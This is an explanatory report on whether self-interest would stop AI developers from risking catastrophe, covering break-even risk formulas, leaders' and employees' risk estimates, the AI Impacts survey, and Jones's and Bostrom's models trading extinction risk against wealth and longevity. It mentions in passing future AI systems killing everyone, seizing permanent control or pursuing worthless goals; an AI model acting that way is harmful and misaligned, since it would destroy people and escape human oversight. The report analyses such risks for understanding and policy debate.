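# Can self-interest restrain AI developers who discount or accept catastrophic risk?

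## What does the appeal to self-interest assume?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some AI researchers, and several of the people who run these companies, think that future systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome that bad, which would also harm the people who caused it. A developer is one of these companies or the people who direct it. Restraint means slowing, pausing or forgoing a step in AI development because of its danger.

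The appeal to self-interest is a reason to expect AI developers to show restraint even without laws or outside pressure. The argument is that a catastrophe would kill the people who caused it, and nobody wants to die, so a developer who understands the danger will stop before causing one.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, defended a careful version of the appeal to self-interest in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work.) He expected the institutions that build AI to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone. His interviewers asked whether competition would push people to build stronger systems despite safety failures, and he said he thought that was somewhat untrue.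 He reasoned that each side in a nuclear stand-off needs the power to hurt the other, whereas a destructive AI system also destroys whoever deployed it. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to reach AGI would win everything, extinction would still be worse than losing. He thought this would make both sides markedly less reckless.

Self-interest was only one part of Shah's optimism. He relied most on gradual progress, in which systems fail in small ways before they can fail fatally, and people fix the problems they see. Without such warnings, a developer's wish to survive doesn't help. Shah put the chance of doom at very roughly 70%, perhaps more, if AI jumped from below human level to far above it within a week.

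Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made a similar argument about humanity as a whole in June 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He suggested that the danger has a "self-modulating aspect" because all of humanity would unite to prevent doom if the chance of it were really high.

Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, claims instead that selfish incentives already keep the pace of development close to what society should want. He was replying to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which describes a coordination problem where everyone might privately think the race mad but nobody wants to be the one urging caution. Barnett answered that a developer cannot impose extinction only on outsiders, as a factory can with pollution, because its founders and staff would die too and its shares would be worthless. He added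 that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also spread well beyond the company that gets there first. He borrowed a model from the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner picks the pace of research at which a little more growth is just worth the extra chance of extinction. Barnett concluded that if developers seem to race, it is because they disagree about the size of the risk or the value of the growth.

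Shah expects developers to avoid catastrophe, whereas Barnett expects them to run about as much risk as society ought to run, which could be a lot. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett still defends acceleration on the grounds that it would benefit billions of people alive today. The model he borrows has a single planner with no rivals, so it implies nothing about the effect of rivalry.

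### Six premises

To conclude that a developer will stop, one has to assume six things about it:

1. It would suffer the loss.
2. It believes that the risk is real.
3. It values survival above the gains.
4. It thinks that its own restraint changes the outcome.
5. It acts on what it believes.
6. It has the power to stop.

The first assumption may not hold if the catastrophe is delayed, even though a catastrophe in the sense above spares nobody. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a large class of scenarios in which the disaster comes decades after the decisions that led to it. A developer who expects to be dead by then would lose only what they care about beyond their own life.

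Some developers do say they believe the second. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But a developer can believe that a risk is real without believing that it is large enough to outweigh the gains.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* provides the most striking counterexamples to the third premise. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Neither man was speaking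 of his own death in particular, and few developers talk this way. The premise can also fail for developers who don't share these views, if the gains are big enough.

The fourth assumption can fail for an employee. A researcher at OpenAI who sees the danger may reason that OpenAI would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. Resigning would cost them a very large salary and seem to save nobody.

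The fifth premise concerns whether people and companies act on their beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without ever picturing their own families dead. Shah, who works at an AI company, gives a more mundane explanation. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that developers care about safety, but that outsiders do best to model them as "apathetic". A system such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can interfere with any of the others, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

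Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the people at the top lack the power to stop the race. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all describe the danger as huge. Grace asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if all four decided they wanted one. She treats getting China's consent and policing a deal as problems that such people could solve, but she does not show how. Her question still has some force, because a developer who could not stop the race alone might be able to stop it with three others.

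### Rationality and the break-even risk

Defenders of the argument often say that a *rational* developer would stop. Economists and many philosophers use that word in an instrumental sense, meaning that a person chooses what best serves their aims given their beliefs, whatever those aims and beliefs are. David Hume gave the extreme case in 1739, when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

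A rational person need not be selfish. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases for billions of people may knowingly risk their own life to develop it, and concern for others can be a reason to continue as well as a reason to stop. A rational person need not be cautious either. Some mountaineers know the death rate on a peak and climb it anyway, after thinking the risk through.

The usual way to make this precise is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Value means value to the person who decides, and money is only one thing that goes into it. Suppose that a developer faces a single choice. Stopping preserves the status quo, which counts as 0. Going ahead brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. The expected utility of going ahead is

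(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is above 0 when G is greater than p × (G + L), so the developer does better by going ahead when

p < G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and stopping are equally good for the person who decides.

Only the ratio of L to G matters. Nobody wants to die, so L is above 0 and perhaps large. But a developer would stop at a small risk only if L were many times G, and would stop at every risk, however small, only if L were infinite. People who take dangerous jobs for higher pay do not place infinite value on their lives.

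If G = 1 and L = 9, the break-even risk is 1/10, or 10%. A developer with these values who believes the risk is 5% goes ahead, since the expected utility is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A second developer believes the risk is 20% but counts the loss as only 3. The break-even risk is then 1/4, or 25%, so this developer also goes ahead, with an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The two look the same from outside, but the first goes ahead because of what it believes about the risk, and the second because of how it values the loss. If the true risk is 20%, good evidence of that would give the first developer a reason to stop, since 20% is above its break-even risk. The same evidence would not change the second developer's decision, because it already believes the risk is 20%.

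AI Impacts describes a case of the second kind. Someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model so far and cancelling the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model dooms humanity. They care about humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as their career, which cancelling would badly hurt. If G is the career and L is humanity's future, a 1% risk breaks even only when L is 99 times G, so even someone who cared far more about humanity than this person does could still deploy.

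The formula also provides a check on Barnett's claim, since private incentives match society's only if the ratio of gain to loss is the same for the developer as for everyone else. Suppose everybody counts the loss as 9, but someone outside the industry, who would get the medicine and the growth without the shares, the fame or the power, counts the gain as 0.25. That person's break-even risk is about 2.7%, compared with the developer's 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the developer's break-even risk is very likely the higher of the two, because the shares that Barnett lists among the things a developer would lose in a catastrophe also make its gain from success larger than other people's.

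### A rival who goes ahead anyway

So far, stopping has removed the danger. A developer whose rival will go ahead regardless faces some danger either way, and weighs only the risk that its own action adds. Call the probability of catastrophe q if the developer stops and the rival continues, and p if both continue. Stopping is now worth −q × L instead of 0, and going ahead is better when

p − q < (1 − p) × G / L.

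Suppose G is still 1 and L is still 9, but the rival alone creates a 20% risk, which the developer would raise to 22% by going ahead. Going ahead is then worth 0.78 − 1.98 = −1.2, while stopping is worth −1.8. So the developer goes ahead at more than twice its break-even risk of 10%, even though it fears death as much as before. If both stopped, each would get 0.

This example is a trap even though nobody in it pushes the loss on to an outsider, so Barnett's point that developers would die too, though true, does not rule one out. The trap depends on the assumption that the rival will not stop. If the developer's restraint would lead the rival to stop too, the developer is choosing between −1.2 for going ahead and 0 for holding back, and it should hold back.

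Restraint might even increase the danger. Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, argued in the discussion of Sharpe's essay that if the United States alone slowed down, it would narrow its lead over China and leave less slack for safety work when it counts most. If he is right, p is lower than q, and a greater fear of catastrophe gives a stronger reason to go ahead. Another commenter replied that the country left in front might use its larger lead to slow down, might pause too, or might lose the leader it had been copying. Shulman agreed that the last point had some truth but still expected the gap to close. Both were stating expectations without measurements to support them.

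### Four diagnoses

There are four main explanations for why a developer goes ahead despite the danger. It may misjudge the risk, either by thinking catastrophe less likely than the evidence warrants or by thinking the harm will not reach it. If Anyone Builds It includes the case of Thomas Midgley, who insisted that his lead was safe and poisoned himself with it. The developer may accept the risk, going ahead while believing that the chance of catastrophe is substantial. It may be trapped by competition, because it thinks its own restraint would change little. Or it may fail to act on its own belief, carrying on even though, given its aims and its estimate of the risk, it should stop. Lack of power to stop mostly belongs with competition, because a chief executive who expects the board to replace them for pausing also has a rival, their successor.

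Yudkowsky and Soares think that people overrate competition as an explanation for developers' behavior, and put more weight on optimism, habituation to shocking levels of risk, and beliefs that people hold without quite feeling them. Their view deserves some weight because they have met many of the people concerned, but what those people say doesn't always fit a single explanation. In June 2025 Musk said of advanced AI and robotics that "most likely it'll be good", that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that even if it turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. The first remark is an estimate of the risk, which may be mistaken, the second is about competition, and the third expresses acceptance, so telling him that he would die too doesn't answer any of them.

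## What have AI developers said about the danger, and do they mean it?

Musk talks about his reasons more freely than most, but many heads of AI companies have publicly discussed the danger. Their estimates of the chance of disaster range from almost zero to about 50%.

Some AI leaders deny the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping invent the deep learning behind today's AI systems, now runs an AI company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as below 0.01%. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to that kind of risk. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (late 2024), which collects such remarks,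 also reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told a reporter he had never once worried about the technology. If these men are right, there is no catastrophe for self-interest to prevent, but if they are wrong, the prospect of their own death won't stop them because they don't expect it.

If Anyone Builds It quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, without a date, as putting the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". It is hard to tell from such a wide range whether self-interest would restrain him, because a developer whose break-even risk is 10% should go ahead at 5% and stop at 50%.

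Amodei continues to develop AI despite stating a high risk. In an interview that *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes without a date, he put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. His phrase covers more than extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable to Legg's. In the simple case without a rival, going ahead makes sense at a 10% risk only if the developer counts the loss as less than 9 times the gain, and at 25% only if less than 3 times. But Amodei does have rivals, so his figure is consistent with either accepting the risk or feeling trapped by competition.

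Altman's public position has changed a great deal. In February 2015, nearly a year before he and others formally founded OpenAI, he opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. When he addressed Congress in 2023, his stated concerns included privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not extinction, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labor market.

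Obsolete attributes the change in Altman's language mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as OpenAI grew, but allows that he may have changed his mind after seeing how AI developed. He may therefore have gone from accepting a large risk to believing the risk is small, or he may still accept a large risk and only talk about it differently.

Musk's acceptance is more explicit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate of the risk as 10 to 30%. In June 2025 he said that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, and that he would like to be alive to see it if it happened. He also said he had dragged his feet on AI for years because he didn't want to make the Terminator films real. By his own account, fear restrained him until he decided that his restraint would change nothing.

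### Making peace with the end

Page and Sutton differ from all of these because they seem not to count the replacement of humanity by machines as much of a loss. The evidence about Page is hearsay. Besides the quarrel with Musk, Obsolete mentions several independent sources who say he has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". Sutton has said in his own words that it is arrogant to think the human form should last forever. This is a value rather than an error about the risk. It makes L in the break-even formula small, perhaps negative, so better evidence that the risk is high would give someone who holds it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think the value rests on a mistaken belief that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. If Page and Sutton do believe this, evidence that a very capable AI could pursue worthless goals ought to matter to them.

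Tristan Harris, who became known as a critic of social media, has reportedly said that some of the people building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have accepted the prospect of catastrophe, provided that their own name is on the result. The claim appears in *Why AI Builders May Have Already Accepted Catastrophe*, an AI-assisted summary of an interview with Harris called "Escaping an Anti-Human Future". The summary condenses Harris's interpretation of whatever the builders said or did. It identifies no builder and quotes none of Harris's sentences, so even the phrase "legacy death wish" may not be his. The claim is worth looking into, but the summary doesn't establish that it is true of anyone. Musk's remark is much better evidence about one man, though he spoke of wanting to watch, which is different from wanting to be remembered.

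### What the staff say

Employees have lately been blunter than their employers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030 or so, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also includes his explanation of why the two companies carry on. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

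Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to three or four. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about AI systems that improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning them.

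His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most power to stop are also the most worried, so the companies are not continuing because their leaders are unaware of the danger. But Marks gave no figures, only his impression of the people he knows, and he may know Anthropic's senior staff much better than those of other companies. He gave two reasons why developers continue, commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. According to Río Negro's *Otro trabajador de Anthropic alertó sobre el descontrol de la IA*, he wrote that developers expect these rivals to misuse the technology or build it less safely.

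Private messages are harder to dismiss as publicity because colleagues writing to one another are not trying to impress customers. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger describe a group chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying". They found similar reactions among researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google. However, a group chat tends to gather people who already agree.

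Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade concedes that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many.

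### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group in December 2024, inviting 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in the previous round.

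Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed don't decide what to build. The leading companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names, so their staff are probably under-represented. Worried researchers may also have been more or less likely than others to reply, and with a 10% response rate, either could have skewed the results considerably. The median answer of 10% doesn't reflect a consensus, since a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

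The answers about pace matter more here. AI Impacts asked which speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Unless the questions about risk and pace went to very different people, many researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster do not want to slow down. They may think the gains justify the risk, or that speed has little effect on it. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can consistently believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about something else from day to day, but people who do so may be less likely to call for a halt.

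### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone also implies that it is powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether such warnings are hype to draw in investment, but her argument doesn't depend on the answer. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently lets them avoid dealing with the harm AI already does, and that such talk increased just as people were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. She also points out that the talk is not new. In 2023 the heads of the major AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

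In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) blames the industry for cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond everybody else. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage constructs expertise. Ball thinks the myth has worked so well that the industry now seems to believe it, which would make the warnings sincere, even if mistaken. LeCun, by contrast, has accused AI executives of spreading fear to get regulators to write rules that favor their own companies, and the American politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of the same charge.

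The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the big companies worry about AI as much as those inside them. He cites the AI Impacts survey, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. He says neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry, but an executive could still repeat it without believing it.

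Alexander has stronger evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debating AI safety strategy, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. He had nothing to sell in 2013, so marketing can't explain why he started worrying, though it might still explain when and how loudly he says so now.

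Obsolete adds that if fear of extinction sold AI, we would expect the heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia to have spread it too, but in 2024 they mostly dismissed it. The companies' lobbying is harder to interpret. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules. A company hoping to use regulation to shut out smaller rivals might have welcomed the bill, so their opposition is evidence against the theory of regulatory capture. But a company whose leaders thought they might die in an accident their company caused might have welcomed it too. TechCentral.ie finds the same tension in 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist called for international coordination on AI soon after Altman took part in a meeting where the American government urged other countries to regulate lightly.

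Whether self-interest restrains AI developers depends on what they believe, so it matters here whether they mean what they say about the danger. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, though, executives' motives are no evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

### How someone could mean it and carry on

Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke with Altman, Musk and Amodei before any of them had an AI company, think people can state such odds and keep building partly because they have grown used to the risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is at least 10,000 times higher, yet researchers casually discuss such numbers. Anesthetists once grew used to risk in a similar way. From the 1950s, their patients died at a rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 for over two decades, which seemed good compared with the rest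 of medicine, until simple monitoring standards cut the rate about a hundredfold.

The comparison with bridges shows that AI developers tolerate far more risk than other engineers would, but it doesn't settle whether they have become numb to danger. Bridge engineers calculate from measurements and long experience, while AI researchers are mostly guessing, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The engineers' standard also exists to protect the public, so it doesn't measure how much risk a person would run for their own benefit. Someone with a break-even risk of 1 in 100,000 would have to count the loss as 99,999 times the gain, and a developer could reject that ratio without being numb to danger.

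They think another cause is attachment to hopeful ideas. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, promises at most a 20% chance of obstacles, and dismisses engineers who write in about specific faults. In their experience, AI executives tend to be in love with some general idea that should make the technical problems disappear, as the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling was with vitamin C as a cure for everything from cancer to heart disease. The posts of September 2026 partly support this. Marks wrote that the companies plan to make present AI systems good enough at alignment research to solve the problem themselves. But he didn't sound in love with the idea, and Hubinger openly said that Anthropic was not clearly on track, so at least some insiders are carrying on without much hope in the plan.

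Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some developers profess a belief they don't feel. Their example is Altman's line about great companies. They find no grief or horror in it, the kind of absence that the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", and they guess that the line let him seem both visionary and relaxed. They also suspect that in 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. So although they are convinced of the danger, they accept part of the marketing theory, at least for the early years.

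They are guessing about other people's minds, and they say so. Because they expect the worst themselves, someone who calmly puts the risk at 10% will strike them as unfeeling, but that person may be less pessimistic than they are. Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI haven't internalized the stakes fits their account, but the private fear he heard from executives and senior researchers does not.

### What the statements can prove

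Developers can state a probability of catastrophe without believing it. Asking them to bet on it would normally test their sincerity, but nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. Their actions are no easier to interpret. If a chief executive says the risk is 15% and keeps building, four explanations fit equally well. She may really think the risk is 1%, and be wrong. She may believe the 15% and think the gains are worth it. She may believe it and expect a rival to run the risk anyway. Or she may think she ought to stop, but not do it.

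Statements are better evidence of what people believe when the speaker risks losing something by making them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well, according to Alexander. But people who resign no longer decide what their company builds, and they may take the danger more seriously than those who stayed. For the leaders who stayed, the best evidence is what they said before they had companies to protect. Those statements show that Amodei and Altman once took the danger seriously, but they don't explain why the two went ahead.

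None of the leaders quoted here claims that he would survive a catastrophe or that his company could never lose control of an AI system. LeCun and Zuckerberg play down the danger for everybody, while Amodei, Legg and Musk give odds on a disaster that would affect them too. Huang comes closest when he says of AI, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there", but he was claiming that the technology is harmless, not that he is immune to it. The idea that developers feel invincible is therefore an observer's interpretation, which laboratory studies of optimism may make more or less plausible. The September posts by Coxon, who had just quit in protest, and Marks, who still works at Anthropic, support the narrower charge that developers trust themselves to build AI more responsibly than their rivals would.

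## Can a rational, self-interested person accept a large chance of catastrophe?

A developer who knowingly accepts the risk and cares only about themselves mainly stands to gain more wealth and a longer life. The faster extra wealth and extra years lose value as a person gets more of them, the less risk those gains can justify.

### More wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Chad Jones, the Stanford economist whose model Barnett borrows, first considers gains in wealth. He imagines AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it is used. Jones says he made up the 1% figure. A planner decides how long to use the AI. Because everyone gets the same gains and runs the same risk, the size of the population doesn't affect the decision, and a purely selfish member of it would make the same choice.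 Jones notes that, to an individual, a 10% chance of human extinction is no different from an event that kills 10% of people at random.

Jones measures how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and being dead has a utility of 0. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The curvature parameter γ (gamma) controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. When γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility can never rise above ū, so there is a limit to how much better any amount of wealth can make life.

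To set ū, Jones uses what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly 6 times average consumption of $40,000. This ratio, which he calls v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as the growth it brings exceeds v times the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

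Under logarithmic utility, v is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and a 1% annual risk over 40 years adds up to a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

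The 1 in 3 figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones also finds that when γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. He calls this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to take the results for γ = 2 or 3 more seriously.

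Rich people should accept even less risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average has a v of 69, and should accept 10% growth only if the annual risk is below about 0.15%. Even with logarithmic utility, a person who consumes more than about $2.2 million a year is past the point at which Jones's planner stops. The billionaires among AI executives could easily spend that much. Their shares may therefore raise their break-even risk very little, although the same shares could matter a lot to a young researcher. Fame and power, which Jones leaves out, may tempt the executives more than their shares do.

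### A longer life

Jones then lets AI reduce mortality as well. In this version of the model, the whole risk comes at the moment when people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. For one selfish person with γ = 2, who discounts the future by 1% a year, expected lifetime utility is

7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g),

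where m is the annual chance of dying and g is the growth rate. Without AI this comes to 325. With 10% growth it comes to about 342, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average, lifetime utility is about 458 and the break-even risk is 29%. Jones's break-even risks for other values of γ are:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
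|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ = 2 or 3, doubling a person's life expectancy justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. Money can raise the value of a year only up to the limit ū, but each year in a second century of life would be about as good as those in the first. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are both measured in years of life, so the diminishing value of extra money doesn't affect the trade-off between them.

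### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about AI, now makes a stronger version of the argument from longevity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. All of them will die without some radical advance in medicine, and about 170,000 die every day. He therefore compares AI development to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

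In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's mortality stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where p is the probability that it goes badly, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%.

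The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI adds only 20 years to the 40, Bostrom's break-even risk falls to 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. When he values each year 3% less than the year before, his assumptions imply a break-even risk of about 44%.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as the idea that superintelligence is worth pursuing even if there is a non-zero chance that it kills the species (Clark, 2026). This wording is much milder than "a 97% chance".

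### Four hundred years

A more modest offer makes it easier to see how much depends on the value of later years. Suppose that a person expects to live another 40 years. AI would give them 400 healthy years if it goes well, and would kill them immediately, with probability p, if it doesn't. The loss is the 40 years they would have had anyway and the gain is the other 360, so the break-even formula becomes

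p = 1 − (value of 40 years) / (value of 400 years).

If every year counts equally, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/400, or 90%. If the person discounts later years at 3% a year, the 400 years are worth 33.3 of today's years and the 40 are worth 23.3, so the break-even risk drops to 30%. At that rate, a year three centuries away counts for almost nothing.

The same calculation for people of different ages gives:

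| Years left without AI | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85% | 54% | 17% | 5% |
| 40 | 90% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| 15 | 96% | 86% | 64% | 47% |

Age hardly matters if all years count equally, because the years anyone would give up are a small fraction of 400. With a 3% discount rate, however, a person with 15 years left should accept nearly four times the risk that a 20-year-old with 60 years left should.

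Additional years may also be worth less to a person because they already have many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, though someone who valued all years equally would be indifferent. Suppose a cautious person would accept at most a 10% risk of death to go from 40 remaining years to 80, at most 10% again to go from 80 to 160, and so on. Going from 40 to 400 takes about 3.3 doublings, so this person would accept a risk of up to 1 − 0.9^3.3, or about 30%. Someone much too cautious to take the coin flip could therefore still accept a large chance of catastrophe.

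Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, thinks real people are more cautious than that. *Full speed ahead!* describes his thought experiment of asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think the questioner was on drugs. He cites no survey, and people may reject the question because they don't believe they would get the 1,000 years. But if he is right about their preferences, most people value later centuries far less than even the 5% column of the table implies. Häggström is 58, so age alone should make him more willing to gamble than most people, but he finds the argument for racing ahead abhorrent.

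### Why not wait?

Developers can launch later, rather than today or never. If safety research reduces the risk over time, a person who wants the 400 years may do better to wait.

Launching now carries a 30% risk, so the person with 40 years left has a 70% chance of getting the long life. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%, and this person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any given year, they have an 88% chance of living to see the launch and then a 90% chance of surviving it. That makes 79% overall, so they should wait. Someone with 15 years left has only about a 72% chance of lasting the five years, and so about a 64% chance of getting the long life by waiting. That is less than 70%, so that person should want to launch now.

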